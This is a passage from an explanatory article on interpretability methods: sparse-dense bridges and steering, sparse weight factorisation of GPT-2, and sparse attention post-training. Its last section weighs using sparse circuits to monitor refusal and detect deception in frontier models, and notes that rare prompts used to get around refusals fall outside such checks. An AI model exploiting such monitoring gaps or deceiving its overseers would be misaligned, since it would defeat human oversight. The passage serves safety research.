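The reconstruction loss isn't enough on its own, because a decoder could reproduce 99 percent of a vector and still lose the small part that encodes the type of quote. The hybrids penalise this error because the dense model would then choose the wrong closing quote.

Ideally, any mixture of sparse and dense layers would work. With eight layers, there are 2⁸ = 256 mixtures. Training uses only the mixtures that switch once between sparse and dense. There are fewer than 20 of these, and Gao and colleagues describe them as a first-order approximation of the full set.

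The sparse and dense models correspond only at the bridges. Between two bridges, the sparse model might use two neurons for a step that takes the dense model two hundred, as long as the results match. These losses are averages over training text, so the two models can differ on rare inputs. Good bridges are evidence that one model can stand in for the other on typical text, but they leave δ unknown.

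### Steering a dense model through a bridge

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by using the sparse model to decide how to alter the dense one. They pruned a bridged sparse model to find its circuit for a task. They then chose by hand one channel that mattered in ablation tests and seemed to represent a recognisable feature, and measured how its activation differed between two versions of a prompt, such as one with a double-quoted string and one with a single-quoted string.

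The bridge assigns each sparse channel a direction in the dense model's residual stream. The program multiplies this direction by the difference in the channel's activation between the two prompts, rescales the result because the two residual streams have different typical sizes, and adds it to the dense model at each token. A steering strength from 0 to 1 sets how much of this vector to add. At 1, the change corresponds to switching the sparse channel fully to its value on the other prompt.

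Both experiments used the same four-layer dense model, each with its own four-layer sparse partner:

- In a double-quoted string, Gao and colleagues changed a channel that represents the type of quote, just before the last attention layer. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.
- After `return True`, which should end with a new line, they changed a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. They set it to the value it would have after `while True`, which should end with a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply, and they call this consistent with a partial edit.

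These results show that something learned from the sparse model can predict the effect of a change inside the dense one. The training made part of this result likely, because hybrids that start sparse can close strings correctly only if the decoder passes on the quote type in a form the dense model can use. But it didn't guarantee that a single hand-picked channel would carry enough of this information to change the answer.

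A successful edit also doesn't show that the dense model has the same circuit, because the direction might encode the type of quote while the dense model detects and copies the quote in some other way. To test this, someone could predict which of the dense model's heads and neurons should matter and then ablate them.

Gao and colleagues call their exploration of bridges (learned maps between a sparse model and a dense one) preliminary. They tested two hand-picked features in one small model. Drori also trained sparse models with bridges to a dense one, but used them to study pruning. No one appears to have published a larger test of bridges since.

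### Factoring the dense model's own weights

Other methods start from the dense model and don't need a second one. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, which are connected by a set of intermediate units. Each unit reads from the inputs where its column of A is nonzero and writes to the outputs where its row of B is nonzero, so researchers can ablate units one at a time, as they would neurons.

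The method looks for the A and B that minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the model's real activations h, with a limit on the total number of nonzero entries. It holds B fixed while improving A, then holds A fixed while improving B, and repeats. A variant without any data minimises the difference between W and AB directly.

Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix W in GPT-2 Small with a product of sparse matrices that had at most half as many nonzero entries as W. They needed only a few thousand tokens of text to get close to the original model's loss, while competing methods that train a replacement needed about a million. On four tasks, the resulting circuits also had far fewer connections than those of the competing methods. The same pattern held for a single matrix in each of several larger models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Exact factorisations with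 dense factors needed more connections, so the gain comes from the sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix.

Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once. The errors accumulated from layer to layer, and the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the values of the nonzero entries, while keeping their positions fixed, reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million, reached 3.45.

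The factored model used 20.6 million tokens and the one trained from scratch used 2.9 billion. That comparison leaves out the much larger amount of text used to train GPT-2, though that training is already done when someone wants to explain an existing model. The factored model is also only mildly sparse. It has about 32 percent as many nonzero weights as the original matrices, compared with 0.1 percent in OpenAI's sparsest models, so a person still couldn't trace most of its units by hand.

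The original weights are still available for comparison, but the circuits were found in the factored model. Yan and colleagues say that a similar loss limits the average drift between the two models but "cannot guarantee agreement with the original dense model on every input". The factorisation also isn't unique, so a different sample of activations or a different starting point could produce different units and circuits.

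They tried one edit on the original weights, using one unit's reading direction to make the model favour "down" over "left" after the prompt "The opposite of up is". This raised the lead of "down" by 0.216 and hardly affected seven unrelated prompts. A randomly chosen unit caused more side effects for a similar gain, while a control that used the model's actual activation on the prompt caused fewer.

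For a proof, this method has one advantage over a bridge. The part left out of each matrix, R = W − AB, is explicit, so a verifier could try to bound its effect. But R is large. For the GPT-2 matrix, when A and B have a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, the Frobenius norm of R is 37 percent of W's if the method uses only the weights and 42 percent if it uses real activations. In Max-of-4, by comparison, the largest piece of the attention table was hundreds of times the size of the next.

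The version fitted to activations leaves out more of the matrix but predicts text better, because its errors lie in directions that activations seldom take on ordinary text. A proof about every input must cover those directions too, unless it establishes that no allowed input reaches them. Fitting the factored model to activations can therefore make a guarantee harder to transfer.

### Making a trained model's attention sparse

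*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* changes the original model, a dense transformer, by fine-tuning it until each attention head passes information between very few pairs of tokens. Most weights remain nonzero.

Every pair of tokens gets a gate that is either open or closed. If q_i is the query at position i and k_j the key at position j, the gate opens with probability σ(q_i · k_j), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A closed gate blocks everything that would have passed from j to i, whereas the softmax always lets a little through. Training then solves

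minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ,

with τ set slightly above the original model's loss. While the loss is below τ, the program puts more and more emphasis on closing gates. If the loss rises above τ, it shifts the emphasis back to prediction.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Gates left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
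| OLMo (7 billion weights) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The GPT-2 experiments used passages of 64 tokens, so an average head kept fewer than ten links per passage. In the best cases, explaining 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer on a task required a quarter as many attention heads as in the original model and a hundredth as many connections. The MLP layers are as dense as before.

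The paper takes the result as a sign that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. If so, the sparse version may reveal the essential computation that the original model also relies on. But fine-tuning could also have moved a task from many weak connections to a few strong ones, creating a circuit that the original model doesn't have. An additional loss keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original's, but only on average.

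Barez and colleagues say the main limitation of this approach is that it requires fine-tuning a trained language model. This matters less to a developer who is willing to deploy the altered model, as Gross recommends for noise suppression, because the explanation then describes the model in use. Deploying the altered model is more realistic with this approach than with a model trained from scratch with almost all its weights at zero, because the loss rises only slightly.

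### Explaining only deception or refusal

For safety cases, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model on a narrow set of inputs and bridging it to a frontier model. This could give investigators specific things to test. If a sparse model of refusal had a channel that was active when a request was harmful, steering the corresponding direction in the frontier model should change whether it refuses. The encoder could also monitor that channel while the frontier model is in use. An explanation might predict failures, as the bracket circuit did, and investigators could check each prediction on the frontier model itself, so a failure found this way would be real even if the explanation were partly wrong.

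Showing that a failure doesn't exist is much harder. If the frontier model and its sparse partner agree on all 3,000 prompts drawn at random from the chosen set, we can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on less than 0.1 percent of prompts of that kind. This result doesn't cover other kinds of prompt, and people who try to get around a model's refusals look for unusual ones.

A narrow training set also makes shortcuts more likely. If a list of alarming words predicts nearly every refusal in the set, a model with few nonzero weights is likely to learn only the list. The frontier model might also use the purpose of a request, and the sparse model would leave that out. Drori's pruned circuits made a similar mistake when two pronoun rules fitted all the prompts. The hybrids would penalise the omission only if it changed predictions on the training prompts.

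Deception is harder still because someone first has to collect examples of it. Those examples would come from cases people already know how to provoke or recognise, but a safety case mostly has to cover deception that people don't know how to provoke or recognise.

Even a narrow set of inputs may need a large circuit. To deceive someone, a model may have to use what it knows about the subject, the listener and its own situation. When Gao and colleagues posted their summary, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large even on optimistic assumptions, and that people might need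 automated tools to understand them. Refusal seems the better behaviour to start with, since prompts are easy to collect and anyone can see whether the model refused.
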